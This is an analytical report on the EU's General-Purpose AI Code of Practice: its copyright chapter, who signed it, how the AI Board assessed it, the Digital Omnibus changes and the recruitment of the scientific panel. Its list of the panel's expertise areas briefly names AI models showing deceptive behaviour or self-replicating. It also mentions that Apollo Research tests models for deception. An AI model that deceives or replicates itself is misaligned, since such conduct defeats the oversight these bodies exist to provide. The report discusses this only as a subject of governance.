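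Peukert and Castets-Renard avoided redefining the legal term by describing behaviour instead. A company that signs promises not to get round paywalls or other technical barriers. But the new rule covers only web crawling, whereas the old one covered all text and data mining, so it doesn't apply when a company downloads a ready-made collection of pirated books. Corporate Europe Observatory cites the non-profit Open Future for this objection to the third draft, and gives the example of LibGen, a database of 7.5 million pirated books that Meta used to train Llama 3. The Act requires companies to have a policy on copyright as a whole, so the drafters could have covered bulk downloads without redefining any legal terms.

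The first draft pointed companies to the Commission's Counterfeit and Piracy Watch List to identify pirate sites. COMMUNIA's *Our analysis of the 1st draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* (2024) objected that the list consists of allegations by interested parties, on which the Commission takes no position. The drafters dropped the list, and in the third draft they relied on findings by courts and public authorities in the European Economic Area.

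Waiting for a court or authority to recognise a pirate site was fairer to the websites but slower. The Swedish rights alliance Rättighetsalliansen complained in *Code of practice for general-purpose AI, third draft* that companies could now scrape every pirate site not yet recognised as one. It was right about the Code, but copyright law still applies to unlisted sites, and a pirated copy is unlikely to count as lawfully accessible. In *Final AI Code of Practice published*, Culture Action Europe also questioned whether only listed sites would count, and objected to the condition that a site must infringe "on a commercial scale". Rightsholders did gain a stricter rule in the last round. The Irish law firm William Fry noted in *EU Publishes Final Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that companies must now actively exclude such sites, where earlier drafts had asked for reasonable efforts.

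### Opt-out signals

Robots.txt is a text file that lists which crawlers should stay away from some or all of a website's pages. It was the only opt-out signal that every draft required companies to obey. COMMUNIA and many rightsholders thought it was badly suited to opting out of AI training. A site's operator can use it to exclude crawlers by name but not to refuse AI training in general. Only the operator can edit the file, so photographers can't use it to protect pictures that appear on other people's sites. It also does little for music and film that circulate mainly outside the open web.

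According to COMMUNIA, the chair replied that robots.txt was the only technical solution in large-scale use, and so the only one companies could fully commit to. Critics wanted a full commitment to any standard that might emerge later, and they got it in the final text. Companies must also obey other machine-readable signals if a standards body has adopted them, or if they are state of the art, widely adopted by rightsholders and generally agreed in talks organised at EU level. The companies also won a condition that they need to follow a new version of robots.txt only if the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains the standard, shows that it is technically feasible.

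None of this settles what legally counts as an opt-out. The directive mentions machine-readable means only as an example of an appropriate way to opt out. Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Office Publishes Third Draft of EU AI Act-Related General-Purpose AI* (2025) pointed out that a German court had read the rule broadly enough to include a declaration in ordinary language, so a sentence in a website's terms of use might be enough. The Code commits companies only to technical protocols, but its drafters added that rightsholders may still opt out in any other appropriate way. A company that fully followed the Code could therefore still lose a case to a novelist whose only opt-out was a sentence on her website.

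### Datasets from others and infringing outputs

Companies often train on datasets collected by others. Under the second draft, they would have sought copyright assurances from the supplier or, for public datasets, examined random samples. The European Commission published a much narrower version in March 2025, under which companies would only have tried to find out whether the collector's crawlers had obeyed robots.txt. The July version omitted the measure.

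COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) gives a rare account of why the final chapter omits the checks. At the last plenary, the chair mentioned that he and his colleague might drop them because every category of stakeholder had criticised them. But not every critic wanted them deleted. COMMUNIA had asked only for a light edit to the first version, to protect openly licensed datasets, and had praised part of the second. The final chapter contains a reminder that copyright law still applies to data scraped by third parties, as it would without the reminder.

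The rule on outputs changed in every draft. The first encouraged model providers to make customers promise not to let their products repeatedly generate close copies of protected works. Providers and civil society groups objected that Article 53 imposes duties on model providers, not on companies that build products with their models. COMMUNIA added that such a promise would in effect require filters, which could block lawful parodies and quotations. The drafters removed the promise and focused the rule on overfitting in the second draft and on memorisation in the third.

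COMMUNIA also argued that Article 53 covers only what goes into a model. That seems too narrow, because the Act refers to copyright law in general and to opt-outs only "in particular". *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (Quintais, 2025) makes the more careful claim that most of the Act's copyright provisions concern training. COMMUNIA was right that an output can resemble a work without infringing it, and the drafters accepted this point. The final safeguards target outputs that reproduce training content "in an infringing manner".

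The chair said the drafters abandoned the word "memorisation" because it is a technical term with no legal definition. They also had to account for open models, because a free licence cannot ban particular uses. They instead required developers of these models to warn users in the documentation that infringing uses are prohibited, which the law firm Freshfields lists as a new obligation in *The final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

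### Complaints and the training-data template

A rightsholder who suspects that a company has used her book can complain to the company, but the grounds for complaint changed during drafting. The second draft let her complain about the unauthorised use of a specific work. Since the third draft, she has had to allege a breach of the Code. If the company got her book in a dataset bought from someone else, she may have no grounds under the Code, because the drafters removed the measure on such datasets. However, companies must now act on complaints diligently and within a reasonable time, which no earlier draft required.

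To complain, a writer also has to know that the company used her book. Nina George of the European Writers' Council told Corporate Europe Observatory that without "full title-by-title transparency", writers can neither complain nor check whether companies respect their opt-outs. This is why rightsholders cared so much about the AI Office's separate template for the public summary of training data, which binds even companies that refused to sign the code.

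According to Peukert's Tokyo talk, a provider must name the large public datasets it used, those that make up more than 3% of all the public datasets for a given type of content. It must also list the top 10% of the domains it crawled, name its crawlers and describe how it removed illegal material. A newspaper might find its website on the list of domains, but a novelist might see the name of a big dataset and still not know whether her novel was in it, because the provider does not have to list individual titles.

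The Act requires only a "sufficiently detailed summary", and a list of every work is hard to call a summary. The AI Office could have required companies to disclose more domains or smaller datasets, but requiring them to list every title would probably have needed a change in the law. The Code's drafters could also have done more. COMMUNIA had asked them to make companies publish the pirate sites they excluded and the opt-out signals they honoured. It later complained that the final version contained no public disclosure commitments. That is true of the summary of a company's copyright policy, which the Code does not require it to publish, but companies must publish which crawlers they use and how they respect opt-outs.

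### Scholars with published views

Would-be chairs could use their publications to prove their expertise, but a law professor's publications are often arguments about what the law means. Anyone who had never taken a position on copyright and AI by 2024 would have had little expertise to offer. The usual questions about a chair's money and employers therefore don't cover whether the drafter had already made up their mind on the disputes the text would address.

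Peukert had already published on several of the questions the chapter covers. In *Copyright in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), he analysed the duty that he would later spell out in the chapter. He disagreed there with Haimo Schack, another German law professor, who argued that the text and data mining exception does not cover commercial AI training. In *Regulating IP Exclusion/Inclusion on a Global Scale* (2024), Peukert wrote that models "do not themselves contain copies of works used for the training". Both positions help AI companies. But he also wrote that nothing about AI training was legally certain, and that companies needed the voluntary cooperation of rightsholders to train safely worldwide.

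There is little public record of Castets-Renard's own position on these questions, and a jointly written text doesn't reveal it.

The chapter is more neutral than Peukert's articles. It assumes that the mining exception can apply to AI training, but so does the Act, which requires providers to respect opt-outs under that exception. The chapter doesn't decide whether a model contains copies. The third draft and the final chapter omit a passage from the second draft, and this change is harder to interpret. The passage repeated a recital of the Act under which the copyright duty applies wherever in the world the training takes place. Wolters Kluwer's *The AI Act provisions relating to copyright* reports that Peukert had called this the "maximalist interpretation" in 2024, as opposed to a "minimalist" one. The omission may not matter much, because the recital is still in the Act and the crawling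 rules have no territorial limit.

A bigger problem arose after the drafting, when Peukert (2026) used the Code to help interpret copyright law in *The relationship between the AI Act and EU copyright law*, a talk in Kraków. He cited its measure on opt-outs to argue that only technical protocols readable by crawlers count as "machine-readable", and its measure on outputs to argue that a provider is liable only for failing to take adequate precautions. He acknowledged the objection that copyright law and AI law are different, but answered that EU courts have to interpret EU laws consistently with one another. That argument is reasonable when both texts are laws, but the Code is not a law.

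The argument is much weaker for the Code. Peukert and Castets-Renard wrote that their chapter "in no way affects the application and enforcement" of copyright law. The Kraków slides quote only the first paragraph of the measure on opt-outs and omit the second, which preserves the right to opt out in other ways. If a court followed Peukert's reading, two professors would have changed copyright law through a document that had no power to do so. Peukert is free to argue for his reading as a scholar, but the Code should not count as support for it.

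### The chapter since July 2025

Most of the large American providers signed the copyright chapter, but Meta and xAI did not. Peukert suggests that companies outside the Code could still justify their own copyright measures to the AI Office by comparing them with the chapter.

The courts soon took up memorisation, the term that the drafters had dropped. Later in 2025, a Munich court ruled for GEMA, the German collecting society for music, against OpenAI. It held that a work memorised by a model is reproduced in the model, and that the provider is directly liable for infringing outputs. In Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the High Court in London reached the opposite conclusion about copies in models, though British judgments don't bind EU courts. Peukert agrees with the High Court. If the Munich court's view prevails, safeguards on outputs will not be enough, because the infringing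 copy would already be in the model, and the Code no longer has a measure on memorisation.

Rightsholders did less well in Hamburg, where the higher regional court accepted in 2025 that LAION had engaged in text and data mining when it compiled a dataset of 5.85 billion image links with descriptions. That case was about building a dataset, not training a generative model. The question of training was before the Court of Justice in Like Company, a case about press publications that was still pending in April 2026. If the Court ruled that the mining exception doesn't cover generative AI, the Code's rules on opt-outs would have very little purpose, since companies would need permission whether or not anyone had opted out.

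The promise to obey new opt-out signals also depends on agreement about which signals qualify. SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* (2025) reports that the Commission opened a consultation for this purpose in December 2025. The stronger wording that rightsholders won in the final text has no practical effect until a signal other than robots.txt qualifies.

The European Parliament went further in a non-binding 2026 resolution. It proposed that if a provider is not fully transparent, courts should presume that the provider used the work in question unless it proves otherwise. It also proposed collective licences for each sector that individual rightsholders could opt out of. The presumption would reverse the burden of proof, as Google and Microsoft had accused the second draft of doing. The Parliament can propose this openly because, unlike the chairs, it can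 help change the law.

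## Member states, the AI Board and the approval of the Code

The chairs who wrote the Code could not give it legal effect. When they finished on 10 July 2025, companies had no official assurance that following it would satisfy the regulator. That assurance depended on up to three further decisions, in which the chairs had no say.

| Step | Who decides | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Each provider | 26 companies by 1 August 2025 |
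| Adequacy assessment | The AI Office and the AI Board | Both judged the Code adequate on 1 August 2025 |
| General validity | The Commission, with a committee of member states | Never granted; lawmakers abolished the power in July 2026 |

### Who signed and who refused

OpenAI and Mistral had signed the Code by 17 July, two weeks before the AI Office and the AI Board published their assessments, according to *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025). Google announced on 30 July that it would adhere to the Code. Both Google and xAI had strong reservations, according to Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice*.

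The Commission's website listed 26 signatories around the time of the AI Board's vote, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgium votes against EU AI code of conduct amid copyright concerns*. By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies for the whole Code, plus xAI for one chapter. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha were on both lists, so the companies that dropped off were presumably smaller.

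Meta was the most prominent company to refuse to sign, saying the Code added legal uncertainty. Apple and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either, although Apple was reportedly invited to the provider workshops.

Signing the Code brings practical advantages more than legal protection. The Commission has promised to focus on whether signatories keep their commitments, and it may count those commitments in a company's favour when it sets a fine. Companies that do not sign have to report their alternative measures and may receive more requests for information. But a signature does not prove compliance, which the Commission has to judge case by case. Signatories also have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, for applying the Code consistently. It gives them a regular forum to discuss what the commitments mean, which the civil society groups and rightsholders who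 commented on the drafts do not have.

### One code or three

xAI's choice tested whether a company could pick its chapters. On the AI Office's signature form, a company commits to the Code as a whole. In its guidelines of July 2025, however, the Commission accepted that a company may opt out of a chapter and lose the benefits only for the duties which that chapter covers. It treated xAI accordingly.

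Peukert, the copyright co-chair, concludes that there are in practice three codes. If xAI can sign only the safety chapter, he sees no reason why another company could not sign only the transparency or copyright chapter.

The adequacy assessment under Article 56 considers whether codes of practice cover the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. No single chapter of the Code covers both, so the Commission had to judge the three chapters together, even though it lets companies sign them separately.

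This flexibility probably gained the Commission one more signature on the safety chapter. It also lets a company leave out the chapter it likes least and keep the benefits of the others. Rightsholders have the most to lose, because the copyright chapter is an obvious one to leave out.

### What the assessments examined

The Commission and the AI Board issued separate assessments on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began to apply. In its opinion, the Commission found that the Code "adequately covers" Articles 53 and 55, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. The Commission counted twelve commitments across the Code's three chapters.

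The Commission compared these commitments with the Act's duties on subjects including documentation, serious incident reporting and cybersecurity, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. The Commission also credited the Code with practical tools, such as the model documentation form and the appendices on identifying and evaluating systemic risks.

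The Commission's most debatable finding concerned key performance indicators, which the chairs had removed in the third draft. CADE reports that the Commission acknowledged the Code had no formal indicators but considered its reporting commitments adequate for now. Article 56 leaves room for that conclusion because it calls for indicators "as appropriate". But without them, it is harder for anyone outside a company to tell whether its safety measures work, and the Act requires the Commission and the Board to monitor whether the Code achieves its objectives.

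The opinion does not affect copyright law, and the Commission can reassess the Code later. A finding about the Code also has little bearing on the public summary of training data, the fourth duty in Article 53, because the AI Office had moved that subject into its own template.

In assessing the Code, the AI Office was also partly judging its own work, because it had chosen the chairs, managed the drafting and given the chairs legal advice. The AI Board was more detached, but not completely, since the AI Office serves as its secretariat.

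### What "approved" means

For about a year there was some doubt whether these assessments counted as approval of the Code. Under Article 53, companies that do not follow an "approved" code must show the Commission other adequate means of compliance. The Act did not define "approved", and the original Article 56(6), reproduced in MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, contained two procedures that might qualify.

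Under one of the Act's two procedures for codes of practice, the AI Office and the AI Board assessed whether a code covered the Act's obligations and published the result. Under the other, the Commission could adopt an implementing act to "approve a code of practice and give it a general validity" across the EU. The Act used the verb "approve" only for the second procedure. On a literal reading, the assessments of 1 August did not approve the code that Google had signed.

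The Commission at first seemed to favour the literal reading. In its questions and answers, it treated approval through an implementing act as a condition for using the Code to show compliance. Inside Global Tech's *AI Office Publishes Final Version of the Code of Practice* (2025) predicted that an adequacy decision would approve the Code and an implementing act would formally adopt it. But in its guidelines, published eight days after the Code, the Commission wrote that companies could rely on a code that the AI Office and the Board had assessed as adequate.

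Peukert thinks the Commission reached the right answer. He points to the General Data Protection Regulation, under which a data-protection authority approves a code of conduct if it finds the safeguards sufficient. The Commission may then give the approved code general validity. The AI Act's procedure seems to be modelled on this one. If "approved" means "assessed as adequate", the simpler procedure has the modest effect and the more formal one the stronger effect.

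His opponents could also use the comparison to argue that lawmakers meant to change the result, since they copied the privacy law's model but moved "approve" from the first step to the second. That seems unlikely, because negotiators wrote these provisions in a hurry at the end of the talks. The literal reading would also have made the compulsory assessment nearly pointless.

General validity was even less clear. Peukert believes it would have made a code the only accepted way to demonstrate compliance, even for companies that had refused to sign. He therefore thought the Commission should grant it only to a code that had been shown to work and had no adequate alternative. On his reading, general validity would have made a voluntary document nearly binding on Meta. Meta could reasonably have replied that Article 53 offers "alternative adequate means" of compliance and makes no exception for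 a code with general validity.

Lawmakers used the Digital Omnibus to remove the problem. The EU published it on 24 July 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). The final text (Council of the EU, 2026) replaces Article 56(6) and drops the procedure for approving a code and giving it general validity. The word "approved" remains in Article 53, where it now almost certainly means "assessed as adequate". The earlier doubt caused little harm because the Commission could not fine providers until six days after the Omnibus took effect.

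The Commission can still impose common rules by implementing act if it finds a code inadequate. But it can no longer take a code that some companies have accepted voluntarily and extend it to those that have not.

### Why governments had little part in the drafting

The idea of codes of practice probably came from the French, German and Italian governments, yet governments contributed little to the first code. The AI Board first met on 10 September 2024, according to the European Commission, before the chairs had started work. But it had no steering group on general-purpose AI until the end of the year, after drafting had begun.

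National authorities had even less influence. The Act lets the AI Office invite them to take part in the drafting alongside providers, but governments had until 2 August 2025 to designate them. None was operating before the chairs finished, so providers took part without them.

The European Parliament had more influence over the Code than the member states did, although Article 56 does not mention it. The chairs and the AI Office consulted the Parliament's working group in every round. Several of the group's members had negotiated the Act and already had firm views on what systemic risk meant, while many governments were still deciding which ministry or agency would be responsible for AI.

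Peukert's explanation, that member states could not keep up with the AI Office's pace, is convincing but incomplete. Governments did not lack information. Google and Microsoft had sent them detailed objections to the second draft, and the chairs offered them workshops after the third. A government with a strong view could have pressed it without waiting for a national authority to open.

The AI Office changed the procedure for the second code, on AI-generated content. Member states contributed through the AI Board before the second draft, and the experts who wrote that draft presented it to the Board in March 2026, according to the European Commission's *Seventh AI Board meeting*. This gave governments a regular channel for input while the text could still change.

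### What governments wanted in 2025

Some governments cared more about the Act's timetable than about the Code. In June 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause in the Act because the standards companies needed were not ready. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) reported that the Commission refused to move its dates that summer. In November France and Germany jointly asked for a twelve-month delay to the rules for high-risk systems.

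In 2026, governments obtained a delay for AI built into regulated products. The high-risk rules for those products will apply from August 2028 instead of August 2027, a date the Commission mentions in a statement attached to the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The delay for other high-risk systems was somewhat longer. Governments did not obtain a similar delay for general-purpose models, so the Code remained important.

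Belgium wanted stronger protection for authors, journalists and other creators. Its digital minister, Vanessa Matz, announced that it had voted against the Code in the AI Board on 31 July 2025. According to The Brussels Times, Belgium had asked for three things during the discussions:

- an easier way for rightsholders to opt out of having their works mined for data;
- guarantees of fair compensation;
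- a ban on crawling websites that distribute illegal content, even when those sites have no commercial purpose.

The chairs could have met the last request by deleting the condition that a pirate site must infringe "on a commercial scale". They could also have required companies to obey more kinds of opt-out signal. But a code cannot create a right to compensation that EU copyright law does not contain. Belgium's list was therefore partly a complaint about the law, which voting down the Code would not have changed.

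The Belgian government conceded that the text had improved since the original version, but did not claim credit for this. Rightsholders had been asking for some of the same changes.

### A rubber stamp or a veto

The Board's vote can look like a formality. Governments had three weeks in midsummer between the publication of the Code and their decision. The European Commission lists no regular Board meeting between 30 June and 24 October 2025, so the vote was held outside the normal calendar. The Board could accept or reject the text but had no procedure for amending it. Rejection would have left companies without a recognised code two days before their duties began.

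Peukert uses the word "rubber-stamped" for the approval, but adds that by July the text already reflected what all the main parties could accept. On this view, the Board didn't need to reject anything because the chairs had written the Code with the Board's approval in mind. The quick approval would then suggest that the Board's power to reject the Code had already influenced the drafting.

The Board's vote could have influenced the text in advance only if the chairs knew what a majority of governments would refuse and changed the text to avoid it. The AI Office briefed the Board in December 2024, the chairs met member states' representatives, and Belgium commented on the substance. But there is no public example of a passage that the chairs changed because governments would otherwise have voted no. Belgium's defeat also shows that one country could not block the Code alone. Blocking it would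 have taken a coalition, and none seems to have formed.

The Commission could shape the Code in advance through its power to reject it, while the Board's approval was much closer to a formality. The Commission's AI Office advised the chairs throughout, could warn them when a draft went beyond the Act, and had to assess the result. A chair who ignored that advice risked having months of unpaid work rejected.

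The Commission and the Board assessed the second code just as quickly as the first. The Commission issued its opinion on 8 July 2026 and the Board endorsed it the following day (Morais Leitão, *Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, 2026). By then governments had at least contributed during the drafting, so a one-day endorsement is less troubling than it would have been for the first code.

The Digital Omnibus has since weakened the Board's formal position. Under the old Article 56(6), the AI Office and the Board assessed codes together. Now the Commission assesses them alone, "taking utmost account of the opinion of the Board", according to the text published by the Council of the EU. The Commission is allowed to ignore a clearly negative opinion, though doing so would be awkward. Member states also lost their vote in the committee that would have considered whether to give a code general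 validity. They still share the task of monitoring how well codes work.

### Where the review stands

Matz said Belgium and other countries had stressed that the vote was "not the end of a process". She also said the Commission had acknowledged that it might have to evaluate and amend the Code sooner than the law required. The AI Office has committed to reviewing the Code at least every two years, so a review should take place by the summer of 2027 at the latest.

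By early December 2026 the European Commission had not announced a revised Code or a date for drafting one. In its questions and answers, last updated in July 2026, the Commission still wrote only that the AI Office "may" facilitate formal updates and propose a streamlined process for them. It did not commit to using independent experts again, so a streamlined update could involve new chairs and another public consultation, or it could be a smaller exercise run by officials.

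The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* does not list a review among the topics of the Board's meeting on 18 November 2026. Members did discuss recent AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, all of which bear on a safety chapter written in the first half of 2025. They also endorsed new rules under which the Board will elect its chair for two years. The chair had rotated between governments every six months with the Council presidency, so the longer term should help the Board follow a review from start to finish.

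Participants had suggestions from the beginning. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society, asked in *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* for more detail on external testing and legal protection for the testers, and for clearer rules on when companies should publish summaries of their safety reports. If the chairs have successors, they could add all of this to the Code.

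The chairs could not change the threshold for systemic risk, another item on its list, because only the Commission can do that. Soder and Prović estimated in July 2025 that about 33 models had already passed it. One provider can have several models, so the estimate does not show that the chairs were wrong to plan for 5 to 15 providers.

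## How the scientific panel was recruited and who sits on it

The Commission appointed the 60 members of the scientific panel on 1 June 2026, ten months after the duties of general-purpose AI providers began to apply and two months before it could enforce them. Choosing the members took far longer than choosing the thirteen chairs of the Code, and the rules were much tighter.

The European Commission set out the rules for the panel in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), adopted on 7 March. It opened the call for applications on 16 June with a press release, *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025).

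| | Chairs of the Code | Scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the rules | The AI Office's call | A binding regulation, then a call |
| Time to apply | 26 days | 90 days |
| Wait between deadline and announcement | 36 days | 260 days |
| Places | 13 | 60 |
| Nationality | Considered, without fixed numbers | Quotas |
| Pay | None | For some tasks |

More than 1,000 people applied, according to the University of Hamburg (2026), where panel member Judith Simon is a professor. That is at least 16 applicants for each place. In its announcement, the Commission did not give the number of applicants or, as with the chairs, its reasons for choosing each person.

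### The long wait

The Commission does not seem to have explained publicly why it took more than eight months to choose the members. It had over 1,000 applications to read, each with a declaration of interests to check. The quotas also meant that officials could not judge candidates one at a time, since appointing a third Italian, for example, ruled out every other Italian.

But the quotas are probably not the main reason for the delay, because the Advisory Forum has no such quotas and took just as long. Its call also closed in September 2025, and the Commission appointed its members on the same day as the panel's. In Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*, civil society groups and researchers complained to the head of the AI Office about the Forum's late start. A staff shortage or slow approval process in the Commission would explain both delays, though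 this is a guess.

The delay did less harm than it might have because the Commission could not fine providers before August 2026. But for ten months nobody could issue a qualified alert, and the AI Office had no panel to consult about classifying or testing new models. When enforcement began in August 2026, the panel had not yet met in person. It first did so on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, and its members were then still working out the scope of their first projects.

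### What applicants had to know

In the European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025), applicants had to show expertise in at least one of eight areas:

- evaluating what models can do, how they tend to behave and what effects they have;
- methods of assessing risk;
- technical safeguards, such as filters and watermarks, and companies' policies for managing risk;
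- risks from misuse and deployment, including weapons, manipulation and discrimination;
- the use of models for cyber attacks;
- providers' own security, for example against the theft of a model;
- risks that emerge from the models themselves, such as deceptive behaviour or self-replication;
- measuring the computation used in training.

Candidates also needed a doctorate or equivalent experience, a record of professional work and "proven scientific impact", and independence from AI providers. They applied with a motivation letter of up to two pages, a CV and the declaration of interests, and could add a statement from a public authority in their country vouching for their expertise. They could apply in any official EU language, but the panel works in English.

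Most of the eight areas concern the safety of advanced models, the subject of the Code's longest chapter, and none mentions copyright. The regulation provided for expertise in "applied sectors, fundamental rights and equality, as appropriate". The call left that phrase out of its selection criteria and instead listed fundamental rights and discrimination among the examples under two of the areas. The change was noticeable after the dispute over discrimination in the Code, although a specialist in discrimination could still qualify.

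### How the quotas divide 60 places

The Act requires fair representation on the panel by gender and geography. For geography, the regulation sets numerical rules covering 30 countries: the 27 EU members plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which take part in the EU's single market through the European Economic Area (EEA). Each country should have at least one national on the panel and may have no more than three. Nationals of the 30 countries must make up at least four-fifths of the members. Switzerland belongs to the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), as Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway do, but not to the EEA, so Swiss experts don't count towards the four-fifths.

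At least four-fifths of the panel's 60 places, or 48, must go to people from the 30 countries, which leaves at most 12 for the rest of the world, including the United States, Britain and Canada. One person from each of the 30 countries takes up half the panel. If the Commission fills all 12 outside places, it has 18 left to distribute among the 30 countries, at most two more to each.

Suppose the Commission had ranked every applicant by expertise, and the top 60 had included 20 outsiders and six Germans. It would have had to replace eight of the outsiders and three of the Germans with lower-ranked applicants. It might then have had to replace others to include applicants from countries with nobody in the top 60.

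The regulation caps the panel at 60 members, and the Commission, which had to consult the AI Board on the number, chose the maximum. With 30 members, one person per country would have filled every seat and left no room for experts from elsewhere.

The Commission may leave a country out if it has no suitable applicant, or if including it would leave gaps in the panel's expertise. The four-fifths rule has no such exception. The Commission must also aim for gender balance "to the extent possible" and, when two candidates are equally qualified, prefer the one from the under-represented gender.

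### The members by country

The European Commission lists each member's nationality.

| Members per country | EU and EEA countries | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Three | Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain, Sweden | None |
| Two | Austria, Czechia, Finland, Lithuania, Netherlands, Romania | Canada, United Kingdom, United States |
| One | Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Denmark, Estonia, Greece, Hungary, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Luxembourg, Malta, Norway, Portugal, Slovakia, Slovenia | Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland, Ukraine |
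| None | Liechtenstein | |

The panel has 47 EU citizens, two members from Iceland and Norway, and 11 from outside the EEA. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an explainer by artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes the panel as having at least one expert from every EU and EEA country, but Liechtenstein has none, perhaps because nobody suitable applied from a country of about 40,000 people.

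The Commission appointed one fewer outsider than the limit allowed, and seven countries reached their limit of three members. This suggests the quotas kept out some people the Commission would otherwise have appointed. Only its assessments of the candidates could show who these people were, or how much better they were than those appointed.

The list does not give members' sex, but their first names suggest that about 25 of the 60 are women, a share close to that among the chairs of the Code.

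### Was it wrong to use quotas?

Before the appointments, an essay in Tech Policy Press questioned whether countries as small as Malta or Cyprus could each supply an expert fully prepared for advanced AI. It urged the Commission to use the exception for countries without a suitable candidate. It said it would be better still to drop national quotas and look for world-renowned researchers with a record of following the latest models and questioning companies' claims. It also recommended including people from independent organisations that test models.

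The Commission found a member from each of the two countries and also appointed several people of the kind the essay wanted. Yoshua Bengio is one of the world's best-known AI researchers. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and Adam Gleave co-founded FAR.AI, a non-profit that looks for weaknesses in them. The quotas evidently left room for such specialists, at least in a panel of 60.

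The Irish Council for Civil Liberties told the Commission in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024) that it would "not find it difficult" to assemble an excellent and impartial panel, because the EU and its member states already fund the best academics. The pool of 1,000 applicants seems to support this, but many of them may have known a great deal about AI and little about testing the most advanced models.

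The quotas are also less restrictive than they seem, because they are based on nationality, not workplace. Mantas Mazeika fills one of Lithuania's two places but works for an American non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, according to CAIS (2026). Alessandro Abate counts as Italian but works at Oxford. Conversely, Sahar Abdelnabi, who is Egyptian, and Maksym Andriushchenko, who is Ukrainian, took up two of the 12 places for outsiders, although both do their research in Tübingen, Germany.

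The quotas spread the panel's seats more evenly across nationalities than across institutions. The University of Cambridge's *Centre for the Future of Intelligence AI panel members announced* names three members who work at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge: Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and José Hernández-Orallo. Two more, Charlotte Stix and Anna Katariina Wisakanto, used to belong to the centre, according to the university. One centre outside the EU has therefore employed or hosted one in twelve of the panel's members. The five still look geographically diverse on the Commission's list, because they are Irish, Italian, Spanish, Austrian and Finnish.

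This is not necessarily a problem, because the panel needs expertise in the subjects the centre works on. But people who have worked together may share assumptions about which risks matter most. A rule about nationality doesn't prevent that, and the regulation doesn't limit how many members may come from one institution or school of thought.

### Where they work and what they study

According to the European Commission, most members work in academia, and the rest work in independent research, civil society or organisations linked to the public sector. The Commission does not give the number of members in each group or field.

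Technical AI researchers are well represented on the panel. Ten members belong to ELLIS, a network of AI researchers across Europe (ELLIS, 2026). Their employers include the universities of Amsterdam and Linköping, the CISPA centre for information security in Germany, and NASK, a national research institute in Poland. ELLIS describes each as "representing" a country, which is misleading because panel members have no mandate from any government.

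The rest of the panel is more varied. Judith Simon studies the ethics of information technology, Jakub Growiec is an economist, and Cassidy Nelson and Jassi Pannu specialise in biological risks. Michèle Finck and Céline Castets-Renard are law professors. Emilija Stojmenova Duh was Slovenia's minister for digital affairs. Because it includes lawyers, the panel is better equipped than the Code's safety chairs were to notice when a technical recommendation raises a legal problem.

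### Four authors of the Code

Four of the thirteen people who wrote the Code are on the panel:

| Member | Role in writing the Code |
|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Chair, technical risk mitigation |
| Matthias Samwald | Chair, risk identification and assessment |
| Markus Anderljung | Vice-chair, internal risk management and governance |
| Céline Castets-Renard | Vice-chair, copyright |

MedUni Vienna's *Matthias Samwald appointed to the EU AI Act's scientific panel* (2026) presents his appointment as building directly on his work on the safety chapter. It helps to have panel members who know why the text is worded as it is, especially as companies and officials start to disagree about what it requires.

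Because of this overlap, Bengio, Samwald and Anderljung would be judging their own text if the AI Office asked the panel whether the Code's approach to evaluating models still works. They are only three of the panel's 60 members, though, and the Commission could give the task to others. The four also can't freely share what they know with colleagues on the panel, because their confidentiality declaration still binds them and the regulation doesn't exempt such conversations.

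### The chair and vice-chair

Under the regulation, the members recommend a chair and a vice-chair by simple majority, and the Commission appoints them. The members nominated Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the Cambridge centre, as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Moës has led The Future Society, one of the non-profits that campaigned for a stronger Code in 2025. The Commission does not give the vote result or name any other candidates. The chair and vice-chair serve for the panel's two-year term, which the Commission can renew once.

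The panel formally has less say over its leaders than the other advisory bodies have over theirs. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Advisory Forum elected its own co-chairs on 16 November 2026, and the AI Board will now elect its chair too. The regulation does not oblige the Commission to accept the panel's nominee, though refusing would be awkward.

The Commission must consult the chair before it assigns members to a task, and the chair can ask for a hearing with outside parties if at least three members want one. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Moës also speak for the panel elsewhere, and discussed cooperation with the Forum at its November meeting.

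### Rapporteurs, contributors and pay

The panel's sixty members are too many to write a report together, so small teams do most of the work. For each task, the Commission may appoint a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors. It chooses them for their expertise and availability, and must consider conflicts of interest and security concerns. Members can volunteer.

The quotas matter less when the panel gives technical advice than when it votes. If the AI Office wants advice on measuring training computation, only three of the panel's 60 members need to understand the subject. In a vote, including one on a qualified alert, every member counts equally.

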